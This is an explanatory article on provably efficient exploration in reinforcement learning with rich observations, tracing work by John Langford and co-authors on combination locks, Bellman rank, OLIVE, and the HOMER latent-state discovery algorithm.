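# John Langford's work on exploration with rich observations and the discovery of latent states

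## Why is exploration hard when an agent sees images instead of states?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Theorists have long had exploration methods that are provably efficient in environments with a small number of visible states, but those proofs give no useful guarantee for an agent that sees through a camera. From 2016, the computer scientist John Langford and several co-authors worked on this problem. They defined Bellman rank, a measure that indicates when a modest number of trials is enough, and later designed HOMER and AC-State, algorithms that recover a simple hidden state from complicated observations.

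Langford worked at IBM, TTI-Chicago and Yahoo! before joining Microsoft Research in New York in 2012. Much of his earlier work concerned contextual bandits, one-step problems in which a learner sees a rich description of a situation, picks an action and learns only that action's reward. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, extended the problem to many steps, assuming that each action has a non-random effect on the underlying state. In his curriculum vitae, *John Langford*, he calls this line of work "latent state discovery". He wrote on 6 November 2026, in *The End of AI Frontiers*, that he had left Microsoft.

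### Rewards, policies and a lock

An agent acts in episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step it receives some information about its situation, picks one of K actions and receives a numerical reward. In two examples from *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), the agent reads a robot's sensors and chooses a motor command, or reads a patient's vital signs and chooses a treatment.

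A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Its value is the average total reward it earns per episode. A value function gives the average reward still to come from a particular state, and a Q-function does the same for a particular action in a particular situation. Q* is the Q-function of optimal play. An agent that knew Q* could play optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q* value at every step.

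The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

A lock might open only after H correct choices in a row, each among K actions. One wrong choice traps the agent in a dead end for the rest of the episode, and the agent earns nothing unless the lock opens. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability K^(−H). The lock in *HOMER* (2020), a post on Langford's blog, has 10 actions and 100 steps, so a random agent has one chance in 10^100 of opening it.

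Many popular algorithms do no better here. In epsilon-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent usually takes the action that looks best so far and occasionally takes a random one. In the lock, all actions look equally worthless until the first success, so the agent has to guess. In another post, *A Real World Reinforcement Learning Research Program*, Langford reported that he had programmed simple versions of such problems and that the usual families of algorithms commonly needed a number of samples exponential in the number of states.

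### Counting visits

If the agent can see the state, the lock is easy. At each of the 100 steps, the agent is either on the right track or in the dead end, so there are about 2,000 state-action pairs in total. The agent can keep a table of the pairs it has tried and retrace known moves to reach an untried one. Every episode fills in at least one new entry, so about 2,000 episodes are enough.

When actions have random effects, one try is not enough to learn what an action does in a given state. The agent can still direct its exploration by adding a bonus to the reward of every state-action pair whose value remains uncertain. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how the bonus draws the agent towards these pairs and shrinks as visits reduce the uncertainty.

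Theorists evaluate such a method by proving a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy has a value within ε of the best one. The number of episodes this takes is the sample complexity. For an MDP with S visible states, Steier gives the best achievable rate as SKH^3/ε^2 episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate grows with the cube of the horizon H, whereas exponential growth would make the method impractical.

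Such proofs are useful in practice because developers can test an algorithm on only a small number of environments, usually between 1 and 20 according to *HOMER*. A guarantee covers every environment that meets its assumptions, so if the algorithm keeps failing, the developer knows to look for an assumption that does not hold.

The table of counts stops working when the agent sees camera images. Even a tiny image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible values, about 10^30, and in a real image sensor noise or a slight change in light alters the pixels. If the agent treats each image as a state, almost every count stays at zero or one, so every situation looks equally new and the bonus no longer guides exploration. The S in the formula becomes the number of possible images. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*,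 note that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the number of images without further structure in the environment.

### Why generalising is not enough

An agent that rarely sees the same image twice can try to generalise from the images it has seen, as image classifiers do. Training a classifier means searching a limited class of functions for one that fits the data. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the size of the class and does not depend on the number of possible images.

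This remedy works for contextual bandits. Langford and Zhang's *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* uses the example of placing advertisements on web pages. The page is the context, the advertisement is the action, and the learner sees only whether the visitor clicked on the advertisement it chose. In some rounds, the algorithm picks an advertisement at random. It then multiplies the observed reward by the number of advertisements and records zero for those it didn't show. On average, these estimates equal each advertisement's true reward, so a single batch of random trials can score every candidate rule for choosing advertisements. With m candidate rules, the number of random trials needed grows with ln m, which is about 14 for a million rules.

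The same method fails over many steps. A random sequence of actions agrees with a given policy at all H steps only with probability K^(−H), so nearly every episode contributes nothing to that policy's score. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, attribute the difficulty to how the data are collected. A classifier learns from a fixed distribution of examples, whereas an agent's own policy determines what it sees. Even with a good function class, an agent that has never got past the third step of the lock has no data about the fiftieth.

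Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford turned this into a theorem. For any horizon H, any K ≥ 2 and any sufficiently small ε, and for any learning algorithm, there is an environment with only 2H hidden states in which the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at most 2/3, unless it uses more than

c · K^H / ε^2

episodes, where c is a constant.

The proof uses a version of the lock. Each step has a good hidden state and a bad one. From a good state, the correct action leads to the next good state and any other action leads to a bad one. Once in a bad state, the agent can't return to a good one. Both states produce the same observation, which contains only the step number. All rewards are zero until the end, when the agent receives 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if it made every choice correctly, and with probability 1/2 otherwise.

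The agent therefore learns nothing until the last step. Each of the K^H action sequences is like one arm of a slot machine, where one arm pays with probability 1/2 + ε and the rest pay with probability 1/2. Telling the better arm from another takes on the order of 1/ε^2 pulls, and pulling one arm gives no information about the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare the rewards the learner would see with and without the better arm. The two cases differ only when the learner pulls that arm, and each pull adds at most about 4ε^2 to the statistical distance between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A learner with T episodes can pull each arm only T/K^H times on average, so it cannot find the better one while T is far below K^H/ε^2.

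The result is striking because the function class is so small by the standards of supervised learning. It contains K^H policies, one for each sequence, and the logarithm of that number is only H log K, or about 230 for 10 actions and 100 steps. A second form of the theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's class contains the right answer. The learner receives K^H candidate value functions, including Q*, and the bound stays the same.

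Jiang and colleagues show that the bound also holds when observations are informative. Their environment is a tree with K branches at every node, and the agent always sees exactly which node it has reached. One of the K^H leaves gives a slightly higher reward than the others. Exploration is still hard because there are too many states, and the agent learns nothing about one branch by exploring another.

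### Hidden states that an image gives away

Exploration can therefore fail because the observations don't distinguish the environment's states, or because there are too many states. Du and colleagues gave the name Block MDP to a class of environments with neither problem. A Block MDP has a finite and preferably small set of latent states, which the agent never sees. When the agent takes action a in latent state s, the environment moves to latent state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Each latent state s generates an observation x from its own distribution q(x | s), and there may be infinitely many possible observations. The defining assumption is that each observation can come from only one latent state. The observations thus fall into separate blocks, one per state, and there is a decoding function f* that maps every observation to the state that generated it.

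For a robot in a building laid out as a grid of 25 squares, the latent state is the square it stands on. Its camera image changes with the light and sensor noise, so the robot may never receive the same image twice, yet any image shows enough of the surroundings to identify the square. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, use a scene from the video game Minecraft as their example, where the observation is the whole history of images so far. If the agent saw only the current image, two identical corridors would violate the assumption that each observation identifies the state, but the images from its route there may distinguish them.

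If the robot had f*, it could replace each image with a square, count visits to squares, and apply the methods for small MDPs. But the robot starts without f*. It has to learn to decode from images that it can collect only by exploring, and it cannot explore well until it can decode them. HOMER is one solution to this circular problem.

Du and colleagues argue from the K^H bound that efficient learning is impossible without the block assumption if rewards can depend arbitrarily on the latent state. This is their defense of the assumption, which may look severe.

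### Few episodes, long computations

The 2016 paper avoided this circularity by not decoding observations into states. Its algorithm, Least Squares Value Elimination by Exploration (LSVEE), starts with N candidate Q-functions, assumes that Q* is one of them, and eliminates the bad ones. Since actions have fixed effects, the agent can return to a latent state by replaying the actions that led there. It collects observations in that state and checks whether the remaining candidates agree on the average future reward. If they disagree, the agent first repeats this process at the states one action further on, then returns to run a regression. The regression tests whether each candidate's prediction for the current step matches the reward received plus the same candidate's prediction for the next step. The algorithm eliminates candidates with large errors, and Q* remains because it satisfies this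 equation.

The agreement check keeps the search small. Once the agent has eliminated candidates at a latent state, the survivors agree on that state's value, so any other action sequence that ends there passes the check immediately. With at most M latent states per step, this search runs the more demanding elimination procedure at most MH times, however many sequences there are. Agreement on a state's value does not guarantee good actions, so in a second phase the agent tries a surviving policy and, if the policy earns less than it should, goes back to learn at the states the policy visited.

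Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that LSVEE finds a policy within ε of the optimum after a number of episodes of order

(M K^2 H^6 / ε^3) · log(N/δ) · log(1/δ),

up to further logarithmic factors. The number of possible images does not appear. The theorem needs deterministic transitions, realizability, and a Q* that depends only on the current observation and action, which every Block MDP satisfies. The rate is probably not the best possible: with M = H = 1 the problem is a contextual bandit, for which a dependence of K/ε^2 was already known.

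This bound limits the number of episodes, not the computing time. LSVEE may have to go through all N candidates one by one. If N is 2^100, the bound uses its logarithm, which is only about 69, but no computer can enumerate the roughly 10^30 functions.

Later papers handle this by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that efficiently solves some standard learning problem over the whole class. Du and colleagues' oracle takes a list of inputs and targets and returns the function in the class with the smallest total squared error. Misra and colleagues stress that this assumption concerns only computation. Enumerating the class could always replace the oracle, so assuming one does not reduce the number of episodes. In their experiments, neural networks serve as the oracle, with no proof that training finds the minimum. In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Jiang and colleagues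 designed oracle-based algorithms for environments with deterministic hidden dynamics.

Assuming an oracle hides how hard the computation is. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), learning in Block MDPs is typically intractable without that assumption because it inherits the hardness of supervised learning, and when the learner has no access to the latent states, it is strictly harder than the corresponding regression problem.

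Krishnamurthy and colleagues also left open whether any polynomial guarantee exists when actions have random effects. In such an environment, an agent cannot count on returning to a state by repeating the actions that led there, so it needs another way to limit the search. Bellman rank provided one.

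## When can an agent learn from few episodes, however many observations there are?

Jiang and colleagues removed LSVEE's requirement that actions have deterministic effects. Their algorithm tests candidate value functions on average over the mixture of hidden states a policy reaches, so the agent doesn't need to know which state it is in. Bellman rank limits how many of these tests the algorithm needs.

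### Contexts and average errors

Their model, the contextual decision process (CDP), assumes little. An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step the agent sees a context, chooses one of K actions and receives a reward. The probabilities of the next reward and context may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode.

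A policy chooses its action from the current context alone, but the designer decides what the context includes. It can be the visible state in a small MDP, the last four frames of an Atari game, or the whole history when a single observation contains too little information.

As with LSVEE, the agent starts with N candidate Q-functions. Each candidate f defines a policy π_f, which always picks the action with the highest prediction. The average Bellman error measures the gap that LSVEE's regression also tested, between f's prediction at one step and the reward plus f's prediction at the next:

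E(f, π, h) = average of [ f(x, a) − r − f(x′, a′) ]

Here x, a and r are the context, action and reward at step h, and x′ and a′ are the context and action at the next step. The agent follows the roll-in policy π until it reaches step h, then follows π_f for two actions. If f predicts 0.7 on average at step h and 0.5 at the next step, and the average reward is 0.1, the error is 0.7 − (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.1.

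While many older methods average the squares of these gaps, Jiang and colleagues average the gaps themselves, so positive and negative errors can cancel. This makes each test weaker but gives the errors the simple structure the theory depends on.

A candidate is valid if its average Bellman error is zero at every step, whichever candidate's policy the agent uses to roll in. In an MDP, Q* is always valid, but other functions can be valid too. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1. A function that predicts 0 for both, and breaks the tie by choosing the first, is valid because its policy receives exactly the reward the function predicts. The agent therefore has to find the valid function whose policy has the highest expected reward.

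### The rank of the error matrix

For each step h, the errors form a matrix with one row for each candidate function and one column for each candidate's policy, which is used to reach step h. With a million candidates, filling in the matrix column by column would take a million experiments. Bellman rank is the largest rank of these matrices across all steps. When it is low, most columns are linear combinations of a few others, so most of the experiments are redundant.

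A CDP and its set of candidates have Bellman rank M if, at every step, M numbers for each policy and M numbers for each function are enough to reproduce the whole matrix:

E(f, π_g, h) = ν_1(g) ξ_1(f) + … + ν_M(g) ξ_M(f)

The numbers ν depend only on the candidate g that supplies the roll-in policy, and the numbers ξ depend only on the function f being tested. Both may differ from step to step. The definition also bounds their size by a constant ζ, which appears in the final result only inside a logarithm.

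In a Block MDP, these numbers have a concrete meaning. The roll-in policy affects the test only by determining how likely the agent is to be in each hidden state at step h. Once the hidden state is given, the probabilities of the current image, the reward and the next image no longer depend on how the agent got there. The error is therefore a weighted sum:

E(f, π_g, h) = sum over hidden states s of [ probability that π_g reaches s at step h ] × [ average error of f in s ]

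The sum has one term per hidden state, however many images each state can generate, so the Bellman rank for the robot in a building of 25 squares is at most 25.

Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and a wrong function has an average error of 0.4 in A and −0.2 in B. Under a policy that reaches A one time in three, its average error is 0.4 × 1/3 − 0.2 × 2/3 = 0, so the fault goes undetected. Under a policy that always reaches A, the average error is 0.4, and the fault is detected. Any function with zero average error under both policies must have zero average error in A, because the second policy visits only A, and therefore also in B, because the first policy visits both. A third policy would reveal nothing more, so the same two policies are enough to test every candidate function.

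Jiang and colleagues proved similar limits for several other environments:

- In an MDP with visible states, the Bellman rank is at most the number of states. It can be much smaller if the matrix of transition probabilities itself has low rank.
- In a predictive state representation, which describes a partly hidden system through the probabilities of future observations, it is at most the rank of that description times K.
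- In a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with a d-dimensional state, it is at most d^2 + 1 for quadratic candidate functions. Their algorithm cannot be applied directly, because the actions are continuous.

The theory does not cover the environments behind the K^H lower bound, for different reasons. In the tree, the Bellman rank is about K^(H−1), the number of possible nodes at the last step. In the lock where the agent sees only the step number, the rank is at most 2, but the function that describes the winning sequence is not valid. It predicts 1/2 + ε at the last step even if another policy has led the agent into the bad state, where the average reward is 1/2. A Block MDP avoids this problem because each observation identifies the state.

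### The OLIVE algorithm

Jiang and colleagues called their algorithm OLIVE, for Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination. It begins by collecting some initial contexts and computing the total reward that each candidate predicts for its own policy. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose the surviving function with the highest predicted reward.
2. Run its policy for a batch of episodes and estimate the function's average Bellman error at each step.
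3. If these errors add up to almost nothing, stop and return the policy.
4. Otherwise, pick a step h at which the error is large. Run the same policy for more episodes, but choose the action at step h at random.
5. Use these episodes to estimate the error of every surviving function at step h, and eliminate those whose error is too far from zero.

The stopping rule relies on the fact that, when a function's own policy chooses all the actions, the function's errors over the episode sum to exactly its predicted total reward minus the reward its policy earns. The predictions at intermediate steps cancel because each appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The prediction was therefore accurate if the sum is close to zero, while a large sum means that at least one step must have a large error.

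Because the action in step 4 is random, OLIVE can test all the functions on one batch of data. As in the advertising example, it counts only the episodes in which the random action matches the function's action, and multiplies the result by K. Only one action per episode is random, so this increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of K rather than K^H.

The Bellman rank, M, limits how many times OLIVE can eliminate functions. Without sampling error, each elimination at step h leaves only functions with zero error under the policy just used. If OLIVE later eliminates at the same step, it has chosen a function whose error is zero under all the earlier policies but not under its own. The new policy's ν numbers therefore cannot be a weighted sum of the earlier policies' numbers, or the error would be zero under the new policy too. With M numbers per policy, this can happen at most M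 times at each step, so there are at most MH rounds of elimination in total. In a Block MDP, each round uses a policy whose probabilities of reaching the hidden states are not a weighted sum of the earlier policies' probabilities.

Real estimates are noisy, so Jiang and colleagues replaced this argument with a geometric one. They treated the ξ numbers of the surviving functions as points in M-dimensional space and showed that each round shrinks the region containing them to at most three-fifths of its previous volume. Since the volume cannot fall below a certain limit, the number of rounds per step is at most M times a logarithmic factor.

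OLIVE also depends on optimism, the rule of always choosing the function with the highest predicted reward. OLIVE never eliminates Q*, so the highest surviving prediction is at least the optimal reward, and a policy that earns this much must be optimal. Without optimism, the agent could spend episodes on functions that predict accurately but have poor policies. In the lock, a huge number of candidates might correctly predict zero reward because their policies end in the dead end. Each would pass its own test, so the agent would eliminate none of them and learn nothing about how to open the lock.

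### How many episodes it takes

If at least one candidate is valid, OLIVE returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best valid candidate's policy. If Q* is among the candidates, this means within ε of the optimum. The number of episodes is of order

M^2 H^3 K log(N/δ) / ε^2,

up to further logarithmic factors. About MH rounds of elimination account for part of this, and each round takes on the order of H^2 M K log(N/δ)/ε^2 episodes. The number of possible observations does not appear.

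With M = 10, K = 4 and ε = 0.1, M^2H^3K/ε^2 equals 40,000 × H^3, which is smaller than the number of action sequences, K^H, only when the horizon is long enough. For a horizon of 10 steps, it is 4 × 10^7, while there are only about 10^6 sequences. For 100 steps, it is 4 × 10^10, while there are about 10^60 sequences.

These figures leave out large constants and logarithms. In the theorem, each elimination round uses 4,608 × H^2MK/ε^2 episodes, times a logarithm. In the 10-step example, that is nearly two billion episodes per round before the logarithm, so the result describes how the number of episodes needed scales but can't be used to decide how much data to collect.

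OLIVE's bound replaces the H^6/ε^3 in LSVEE's bound with H^3/ε^2, but it also replaces M with M^2. OLIVE's bound is probably not the best possible. For MDPs with M visible states per step, Jiang and colleagues proved only that every algorithm needs at least on the order of MKH/ε^2 episodes. In contextual bandits, which are the one-step case, OLIVE achieves the optimal rate.

The agent does not have to know M in advance, because it can start with a small guess and double it until OLIVE succeeds. This leaves the order of the bound unchanged. The need for a valid candidate is harder to relax. If the best available function has errors of up to θ, the policy may lose a further 8H√M × θ in reward. Jiang and colleagues call this graceful degradation, but with M = 10 and H = 100 the multiplier is about 2,500, so an error of 0.0001 could reduce the policy's reward by 0.25, a quarter of the maximum.

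### The cost of computing

Like LSVEE, OLIVE has to go through every candidate function. Jiang and colleagues themselves called this the algorithm's biggest drawback and wrote that it had to be solved before they could evaluate OLIVE in experiments.

Dann and colleagues investigated whether oracles could replace the enumeration. They considered an oracle that finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a set of examples, one that solves linear programs over value functions, and one that performs least-squares regression. They proved that OLIVE cannot run with polynomially many basic operations and calls to these oracles unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

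The proof uses small MDPs in which the agent sees the state and the candidates are all possible tables of values. All three oracles run in polynomial time there, so if OLIVE could be implemented efficiently with them, it would too. But Dann and colleagues showed that choosing the most optimistic function that has passed all earlier tests is NP-hard even in this setting. Standard methods solve small MDPs easily, but OLIVE's problem is harder, partly because its tests constrain averages over many states and it has to choose the policy and its predicted values jointly.

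The result concerns OLIVE and does not rule out other efficient algorithms. For deterministic hidden dynamics, the same paper introduced VALOR, which separates the two choices. VALOR stores an estimated value for each hidden state it explores and works backwards from the end of the episode. With the future values fixed, finding a good policy becomes a classification problem that an oracle can solve. In exchange, VALOR has a weaker bound on the number of episodes, of order M^3H^8K/ε^5 times logarithmic factors. Like LSVEE, it also needs to return to the same hidden state repeatedly.

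HOMER later avoided this obstacle in Block MDPs by learning to distinguish the hidden states. Theorists have since studied which oracles such algorithms need. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that a regression oracle is not enough for reward-free learning (exploring before knowing the reward) in Block MDPs. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) identifies a minimal oracle for ordinary episodic learning in Block MDPs.

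### Broader measures than Bellman rank

A low Bellman rank is sufficient for learning from a modest number of episodes, but it is not necessary. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018), Sun, Jiang, Langford and colleagues replaced candidate value functions with candidate models of the environment. Each model predicts the next context and reward, and the agent eliminates models whose predictions differ detectably from what happens. The corresponding measure, witness rank, is never larger than the Bellman rank of the value functions derived from the same models.

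An agent that learns a model of its environment can need exponentially fewer episodes than one that uses contexts only through the values of its candidate functions. Sun and colleagues proved this for factored MDPs, in which the state consists of many variables that each depend on only a few others. Their model-based algorithm needs a polynomial number of episodes in these environments. In some of them, any method of the second kind needs on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps in an episode. But the model-based agent must start with a class that contains a correct model of the environment, which is a stronger requirement than containing the optimal value function Q*.

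Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, generalised the argument that bounds the number of rounds OLIVE needs. The Bellman eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of roll-in distributions in which each distribution can reveal a substantial error that was small under all the earlier ones. It does not require the errors to fit into M dimensions. Every problem with low Bellman rank has a low Bellman eluder dimension, and OLIVE can also learn the wider class of problems where only the latter is low. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) applies the measure to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

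Jin and colleagues also introduced GOLF, an algorithm whose number of episodes grows linearly with Bellman rank, while OLIVE's grows quadratically. GOLF additionally assumes completeness, which means that for any candidate in the class, the function that gives the average reward plus the candidate's best prediction at the next step is also in the class. Adding candidates can break completeness, although it can never remove Q* from the class.

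*Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) keeps the product structure of Bellman rank but allows it to apply to other quantities that bound the Bellman error. The framework covers many problems in which the agent learns a model, including factored MDPs.

Steier arranges these measures in a single hierarchy, with Bellman eluder dimension as the most general, but the original papers do not support that ordering. Both Jin and colleagues and Du, Kakade and colleagues state that neither of their frameworks contains the other. Steier also calls Bellman rank and witness rank incomparable, which conflicts with the inequality Sun and colleagues proved.

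Steier stresses that a small value of any of these measures does not guarantee a fast algorithm. GOLF's search for the most optimistic function is intractable in general. Sun and colleagues' algorithm has no obvious efficient implementation either, although the hardness proof for OLIVE does not apply to it.

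## How can an agent discover the states and explore them at the same time?

Misra and colleagues' algorithm, HOMER, avoids OLIVE's intractable search by learning to decode observations into hidden states. But the agent needs a decoder to explore and has to explore to learn one, a circular problem that OLIVE didn't have. HOMER handles this by working through the episode one step at a time. It uses known routes to the states at one step to collect observations of the states at the next, sorts those observations into groups, and learns a route to each group.

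Du and colleagues had already tried this approach with an algorithm called PCID, which groups observations by predicting the action and the earlier group that led to them. Its guarantee requires that every episode start in the same hidden state and that the hidden states satisfy a margin condition, which makes them easy enough to tell apart. HOMER needs neither condition.

### Which observations belong together

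HOMER groups observations that are kinematically inseparable, a term Misra and colleagues introduced for observations with the same forward and backward dynamics. Two observations x₁ and x₂ have the same forward dynamics if each action leads to the same distribution of next observations from both. They have the same backward dynamics if both give the same information about the previous observation and action, whatever the agent believed about these beforehand.

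Exploration needs only the backward half of the definition. Suppose that in one square of a building, 3% of the robot's images show a clear sky with a certain lamp on, and 1% show the same sky with the lamp off. If one policy reaches the square twice as often as another, it produces both images twice as often. A policy that maximises visits to one image therefore also maximises visits to the other, so the agent needs only one policy per group, however many images the group contains.

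Observations from the same hidden state are always inseparable, so there are never more groups than hidden states. There can be fewer only when no experiment could tell some of the states apart. For example, a designer could split one state into two by assigning 80% of its observations to the first and 20% to the second. The agent's experience would not change, and HOMER would treat the two as one state.

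### One round of HOMER

The aim of each round is to find a policy cover for the current step. A set of policies is an α-policy cover if, for every hidden state, at least one policy in the set reaches that state with at least α times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible policy reaches a square in 60% of episodes, a 1/2-policy cover contains a policy that reaches it in at least 30%.

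Given covers for all earlier steps, HOMER proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random policy from the previous step's cover, follow it to that step and take a random action. Record the observation before the action, the action and the observation after it. Do this twice.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, store the first transition as it happened, with the label 1. On tails, replace its last observation with the one from the second transition and label this imposter 0.
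3. After collecting many examples, train a classifier to tell real transitions from imposters. The classifier has a discrete bottleneck: it must assign each observation to one of N groups and can use only the group in its prediction.
4. For each group of next observations, create an internal reward that pays 1 if the agent sees a member of the group at the current step and 0 otherwise. Learn a policy that maximises it.
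5. Use the resulting N policies as the cover for the current step, and move on to the next.

The ideal classifier has a simple form. Let T be the probability that the recorded action leads to a particular next state, and let ρ be the overall frequency of that next state in the data. Real transitions contain the state with probability T and imposters with probability ρ. Since the two kinds are equally common, the probability that an example is real is

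T / (T + ρ).

If T = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, this is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. It is 1/2 when the action makes the next state no more or less likely than usual, and 0 when the action can't lead there.

If the ideal classifier puts two next observations in the same group, it gives them the same output for every earlier observation and action, so their transition probabilities must be proportional. The common factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so both observations give the same information about the past, which is the backward condition. The argument also depends on the previous cover, because if the agent had never visited some earlier state, the classifier might have no examples to separate two groups that only this state distinguishes.

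Learning the policies in step 4 takes some care, because the best way to reach a state may not begin with the best way to reach any earlier state. Suppose one action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and both rooms have a door to the goal. A second action leads to A with probability 0.6 and to a dead end otherwise, and a third does the same for B. The best policies for reaching A and B use the second and third actions, but the best policy for reaching the goal uses the first, which always leads to a room with a door to the goal.

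HOMER therefore trains each policy from scratch with an existing method, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which works backwards, starting with the last action before the target. PSDP then moves one step earlier and uses that step's cover to reach a variety of states. It tries random actions there, then follows the later actions it has already learned. Each step becomes a contextual bandit problem, like choosing advertisements. Once HOMER has covers for all steps, it runs PSDP again with the real reward.

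### The guarantee and what it assumes

Misra and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, HOMER produces a 1/2-policy cover for every step and a policy within ε of the best one for the given reward. The number of episodes is of order

N^8 K^4 H / η^3 + N^6 K H · ln(|Φ|/δ) / η^3 + (N^5 H^4 K / η^2 + N^2 H^3 K / ε^2) · ln(|Π|/δ),

up to further logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of groups the classifier may use, K the number of actions, |Φ| the number of candidate grouping functions and |Π| the number of candidate policies. The number of possible observations does not appear. Only the last term depends on ε, and it is the cost of learning a policy for a particular reward once the covers exist.

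The first term is very large. For the robot in a building of 25 squares, N^8 alone is about 1.5 × 10^11, and doubling N multiplies the term by 256. Like OLIVE's bound, this one does not predict how much data a real robot would need.

For each hidden state, the guarantee assumes that some policy reaches it with probability at least η. If the rarest state can be reached only 1% of the time, 1/η^3 is a million, and if a state is unreachable, the guarantee no longer holds. The designer also has to supply a value of η that is low enough and a value of N that is at least the true number of groups.

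The classifier's function class must contain the ideal classifier, a condition called realizability here. This holds if the candidate grouping functions include a correct one. The policy class must satisfy a stronger condition, policy completeness. For any policy the agent follows later, and for the real reward or any internal reward that HOMER might create, the class must contain a rule that picks the best current action for every observation.

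HOMER needs two oracles to run efficiently, one for contextual bandit problems and one for least-squares regression with the discrete bottleneck. The bottleneck makes the regression non-convex, so standard guarantees for convex regression don't apply, but this did not hinder HOMER in the experiments.

The internal rewards don't depend on the real reward, so HOMER tries to learn a policy for reaching every reachable state, including harmful ones. If a robot can fall down a staircase, HOMER will train a policy to do so, and the guarantee requires that policy to fall at least half as often as any other policy would. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but it could damage a physical robot.

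### The diabolical combination lock

Misra and colleagues tested HOMER on a harder version of the lock, which they called the diabolical combination lock. Each step has two good states and one bad state. Each good state has its own correct action, which leads to either of the next two good states with equal probability. Any other action leads to the bad state, which the agent can't leave. The agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct final action. It also earns 0.1 half the time when it moves from a good state to the bad one, so the early rewards encourage wrong actions.

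With 100 steps and 10 actions, random play is as hopeless as in the simpler lock. Memorising a sequence of actions doesn't help either, because the two good states have different correct actions at about 90 of the steps and the agent lands in one or the other at random. The agent has to work out its state from a vector of 128 numbers that encodes the state and the step mixed together, with added random noise.

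Each algorithm had up to 10 million episodes to find a policy worth at least half the optimum:

| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| A2C and PPO, two standard methods | Failed beyond horizon 3 |
| A2C and PPO with a novelty bonus (RND) | Solved horizons up to 25, failed at 50 and 100 |
| PCID | Failed at every horizon |
| HOMER | Solved every horizon tested, up to 100 |

A2C and PPO learned to collect the misleading reward of 0.1 instead of reaching the larger one. Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a bonus when a network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network, which tends to happen on unfamiliar observations. The bonus helped, but visits to the good states still declined at later steps. PCID could not distinguish the two good states, so its policies, which choose actions by group, had to take the same action in both. HOMER made only one grouping error over all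 100 steps.

The lock is an artificial environment that largely fits HOMER's assumptions. It is easier than the general problem in that the best policies for one step can be extended to the next, as Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*. HOMER's implementation used this by first trying to add one action to an existing policy and running the full PSDP procedure only if that failed. Mhammedi and colleagues also note that the noise occasionally lets two hidden states produce the same observation, so the lock is not strictly a Block MDP and is in that respect harder than the theory allows.

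### Why simpler ways of learning states can fail

Practical exploration methods often learn a representation of the observations by solving an easier prediction problem. Misra and colleagues constructed small Block MDPs in which several of these methods fail when used in place of HOMER's classifier.

One popular method predicts the agent's last action from the observations before and after it. Suppose the agent can reach two rooms only by turning left. The answer "left" is correct for both, so a predictor can be perfect without distinguishing them and may put them in one group. An agent that earns a reward for reaching this group can collect it every time by going to the same room, and it may never visit the other. If the unvisited room is the only way to a later part of the environment, the agent cannot explore that part either.

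PCID's richer prediction target, the previous action together with the previous group, fails when the starting state is random, because no earlier group exists to separate two possible starting states. PCID therefore merges them, and the error carries into later steps. In one example, the best policy reaches a pair of states with certainty, but a policy that treats both starting states alike reaches them at most half the time. When several copies of this example follow one another, the second policy's probability of success falls exponentially with the horizon.

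Autoencoders fail for a different reason. They compress an observation and then try to reconstruct it, so they keep whatever most reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose an observation has 10 bits, of which one gives the hidden state and the other nine are coin tosses, and the autoencoder can keep only one bit. If one state occurs 90% of the time, keeping the state bit leaves nine tosses to guess, with 4.5 errors on average. Keeping a coin toss and always guessing the common state gives 4.1 errors on average, 0.1 from the state and 4 from the other eight tosses. The autoencoder with fewer errors therefore discards the state bit, which is the only one that matters for exploration.

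Misra and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. The methods may still work well in practice, or in algorithms structured differently from HOMER.

### Removing the reachability assumption

HOMER depends on η, but a designer usually can't check how reachable the hidden states are. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, removed the reachability assumption with an algorithm called BRIEE. It learns about all steps at once and returns to the idea of counting visits, but counts them for estimated hidden states instead of images. In each round, BRIEE collects data with its latest policy, updates its decoder, and adds a bonus to the reward for rarely tried state-action pairs. It then computes a new policy for the combined reward.

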